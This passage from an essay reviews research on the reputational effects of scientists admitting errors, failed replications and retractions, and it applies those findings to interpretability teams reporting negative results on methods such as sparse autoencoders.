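*The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) reports an online experiment with 281 published scientists that tested whether people are right to fear for their reputations. Some participants thought of a finding of their own that they were proud of, and others thought of a prominent finding by another scientist. All imagined that an independent laboratory had twice failed to replicate the finding and had published the failure. In this scenario, the original scientist then wrote online either that they had been wrong or that they still thought the effect was real.

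Participants rated the damage to the scientist's reputation from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more damage. The average was 2.87 among those who imagined their own finding had failed and 2.24 among those judging someone else. Fetterman and Sassenberg concluded that scientists overestimate the harm. But the first group predicted how other scientists would react, while the second described how they themselves would react, so some of the gap may come from people thinking they are more forgiving than they are.

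Onlookers gave scientists who admitted being wrong an average score of 2.09, compared with 2.38 for those who didn't, where lower scores were more favorable. The largest difference was in how they viewed the original study, including whether they suspected questionable research practices. Fetterman and Sassenberg reported a benefit on three of their five measures, though one of the three was a total that included the other four. Participants who imagined that the finding was their own expected admission to make almost no difference overall (2.85 against 2.90). They worried mainly about the failed replication.

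The earlier experiment by Fetterman's team did not include a scientist who said nothing, so we can't tell whether admitting the error helped or refusing to admit it hurt. *No harm in being self-corrective*, by Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, suggests the second. In its two studies, with 702 participants in total, the public saw researchers who criticised their own work as more trustworthy and credible. The second study found that this was largely because people rated researchers lower when they offered no self-criticism. In newer experiments, which the University of Houston's *Common* described in January 2026, Fetterman's team added a scientist who answered "I have no comment". Participants still had more trust in the scientist who admitted the error. Declining to comment can look evasive, though, so the comparison was not fully neutral.

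Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, studied a situation closer to that of a team testing its own method. They surveyed 4,786 American adults about a Researcher X who had published an interesting result, then asked how various later events changed their opinion of the researcher. The table gives each change in standard deviations, which compare its size with the usual spread in people's answers.

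| What happened next | Change in rated ability | Change in rated ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher replicated the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X failed to replicate it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X failed to replicate it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on without following it up | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Publishing a failure to replicate their own result raised scientist X's ability ratings about as much as a successful replication by someone else did, and raised their ethics ratings more, even though people had less faith in the result. Moving on was worse for X's reputation than dismissing a failure. The closest equivalent to moving on in interpretability is a team that stops using a method and never explains why.

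A smaller sample of 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers, though they were more forgiving of a researcher who moved on. They also compared a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results. By wide margins, they considered the first the better and more ethical scientist but expected the second to be more likely to get a job and keep it. Colleagues' approval may therefore do little to help the career of someone who reports a failure.

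A real admission of error comes with colleagues, rivals and a history. Ebersole and colleagues, however, told participants almost nothing about Researcher X, and Fetterman and Sassenberg had people think of a real finding but imagine the failed replication and the scientist's response. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues found across five preregistered studies with 2,034 people that describing a scientist as intellectually humble was enough to make them seem more trustworthy.

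### Citations and careers after retractions

*The Retraction Penalty* (2013), by Susan Feng Lu, Ginger Zhe Jin, Brian Uzzi and Benjamin Jones, compares the earlier papers of scientists who had a paper retracted, or formally withdrawn by a journal, with closely matched papers by other people. After the retraction, each earlier paper lost an average of 6.9% of its citations per year. This loss disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves.

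Their result is the most direct evidence that admitting an error protects a scientist's reputation, but the kind of error may explain part of it. People who report their own errors have usually made honest mistakes, while people who commit fraud rarely turn themselves in. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 1,100 retractions and found that other papers on related topics lost 5 to 10% of their citations, with larger losses after fraud or misconduct than after honest mistakes. If readers are more lenient about honest mistakes whoever reports them, self-reporting may matter less than it seems. A fairer test would compare honest mistakes that scientists reported themselves with honest mistakes that someone else found.

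How many citations scientists lose after a retraction depends partly on their standing. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2018) found that a retraction hardly affected citations to the earlier work of eminent co-authors, while less eminent co-authors lost a substantial number of citations, especially if they had worked with eminent ones.

*Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) examined whether authors kept publishing. It linked 4,578 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015 to 14,579 authors, excluding anyone with more than one retraction. Of those who eventually stopped publishing, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. Because many researchers publish only briefly, the study also matched 2,743 retracted authors with similar authors who had no retraction. The retracted authors still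 stopped earlier, and the gap was larger when the retraction attracted more attention online. Authors within about three years of their first paper were much more likely to stop than more experienced ones.

Authors who kept publishing after a retraction later had more collaborators than the authors they were matched with. Memon and colleagues suggested that retracting one's own paper might signal integrity and attract collaborators, but they did not test this. The difference appeared after both author-led and journal-led retractions, so there is little reason to think that self-reporting explains it.

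### The failures that nobody can count

A negative result on a team's own method reaches the public only if the team runs a test that the method could fail, believes the result and publishes it. Suppose twenty teams use a method, ten test it properly, six of those find that it fails and one publishes. Outsiders see one failure among twenty teams, although the method failed in six of ten proper tests.

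If the 17% disclosure rate from Rohrer and colleagues applied to interpretability, there would be about five private losses of confidence for every public one. There is no evidence that it does, and a survey like theirs would miss researchers who never ran the test that would have changed their minds. Kantamneni and colleagues found only a few negative results on SAEs in early 2025, possibly because researchers kept their doubts private or never ran the tests.

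The failures that become public are probably also unusual. If uncertainty is the most common reason for silence, clear failures are more likely to become public than ambiguous ones, which are common in interpretability. Failures of little-known methods are less likely to be reported, since their developers may think nobody needs a correction.

Selection also makes teams look faster at correcting themselves than they are. In another invented example, three teams take 4, 11 and 30 months to report that their methods have failed, and two never do. An average delay calculated after two years would include only the first two reports and come to 7.5 months. Memon and colleagues had a similar problem with authors who were still publishing when their data ended, and used a statistical model that includes such unfinished cases. Doing the same for interpretability would require a list of claims made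 for methods, including those nobody has corrected.

The problem also puts open teams at a disadvantage, because readers may assume that a laboratory with no published failures has better methods. Rebecca Willén, who took part in the Loss-of-Confidence Project, made a related argument that if journals retract only papers whose authors admit to questionable research practices, some readers will conclude that the remaining papers are free of them. She proposed that researchers add a statement to every paper about how they did the research.

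Teams could reduce the problem by announcing important tests before running them, so that readers would notice a missing result. An anonymous survey of interpretability researchers would give a rough idea of how much they have kept private.

### What makes an admission believable

Most of these experiments measured whether people trust someone who admits an error, not whether the admission was correct. That leaves four plausible reasons to believe an admission, some better supported than others.

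Rohrer and colleagues argue that authors know their own studies best and are biased in their favour, so if they lose confidence in a finding, the evidence against it is probably strong. This is plausible but untested, because nobody in these studies checked whether authors' doubts turn out to be right more often than outsiders' doubts. The reputation experiments also complicate the argument, because admitting an error is less of a sacrifice if it wins approval. However, the argument depends on the harm authors expect, and Fetterman and Sassenberg's participants did expect a failed replication to hurt them. An author's interests can also change. By the time DeepMind published its negative result on harmful intent in March 2025, the team had decided to spend less time on SAEs, and the result helped to justify that decision.

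The statements in the Loss-of-Confidence Project suggest that admissions of error are more useful when they are specific. Chabris, for example, disclosed that he had tried several rules for discarding trials. Few readers of his paper could have known this, and the disclosure let them judge for themselves how far to trust the result. A general statement of doubt would have told them much less. The statements are only examples, though, and the project did not compare specific admissions with vague ones.

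**Others can repeat the test.** The project has one good example of how openness helps outsiders check a claim. Ben Jones, Lisa DeBruine and two colleagues had published a study on testosterone and women's preferences for make-up, along with their data and analysis code. Another researcher who wanted to use these for a workshop noticed that the statistical model left out something important. Jones and DeBruine spent a couple of days investigating, found that their key effect was no longer significant and asked the journal to retract the paper. Similarly, Huang and colleagues could audit OpenAI's neuron explanations because OpenAI had released them. Openness should help outsiders check negative claims just as much, though the claims in both of these cases were positive.

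**Others found the same result.** This condition has the best support, because it follows from simple probability. If each of two tests has a 20% chance of wrongly showing that a method fails (an invented figure), the chance that both do is only 4%, provided their errors are independent. If both tests use the same badly trained SAE, the chance could be close to 20%. Much of the evidence behind DeepMind's decision came from one collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope, so the results agreed partly because they had a common source. Outside teams reduce the risk of a shared bias, but they also need different tools to reduce the risk of a shared fault.

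### From psychology departments to company laboratories

Several of these results may not apply to researchers at AI companies. Of the scientists in the Loss-of-Confidence survey, 93% worked at universities or research institutes. Fetterman and Sassenberg's sample consisted mostly of psychologists, whose field was then in a public argument about failed replications. On a five-point scale from "hardcore replicator" to "replications are unimportant", about half chose the second point and 1% chose the last. People who support replication so strongly are likely to approve of admitting an error. Memon and colleagues could not separate academic authors from those in industry.

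Company researchers may have stronger reasons to stay silent about a method's failure. Their employer can have a say in what they publish, and it may use the method to help sell products or raise money. Outsiders also can't repeat an experiment on a model whose weights the company keeps private, so they are less likely to expose a failure that the team doesn't report.

Other differences make admissions easier for interpretability teams. In the survey, 52% of those who had lost confidence in a finding gave questionable research practices as the main reason, which is embarrassing to admit. The interpretability teams mostly reported that a method was less useful than they had hoped. The original SAE papers could still be right about reconstruction and sparsity even if SAE probes performed worse than linear probes, so nobody had to admit doing the earlier research badly. Informal notes such as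 Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* also give researchers a place to report failures, which a quarter of the survey respondents who had stayed silent said they lacked.

Seniority might matter in companies too. Jin and colleagues studied retractions, which are much more serious than a disappointing comparison with a simpler method. If the pattern holds for milder admissions, a well-known researcher can report a failure with little harm to their reputation, while a junior co-author's reputation may suffer more.
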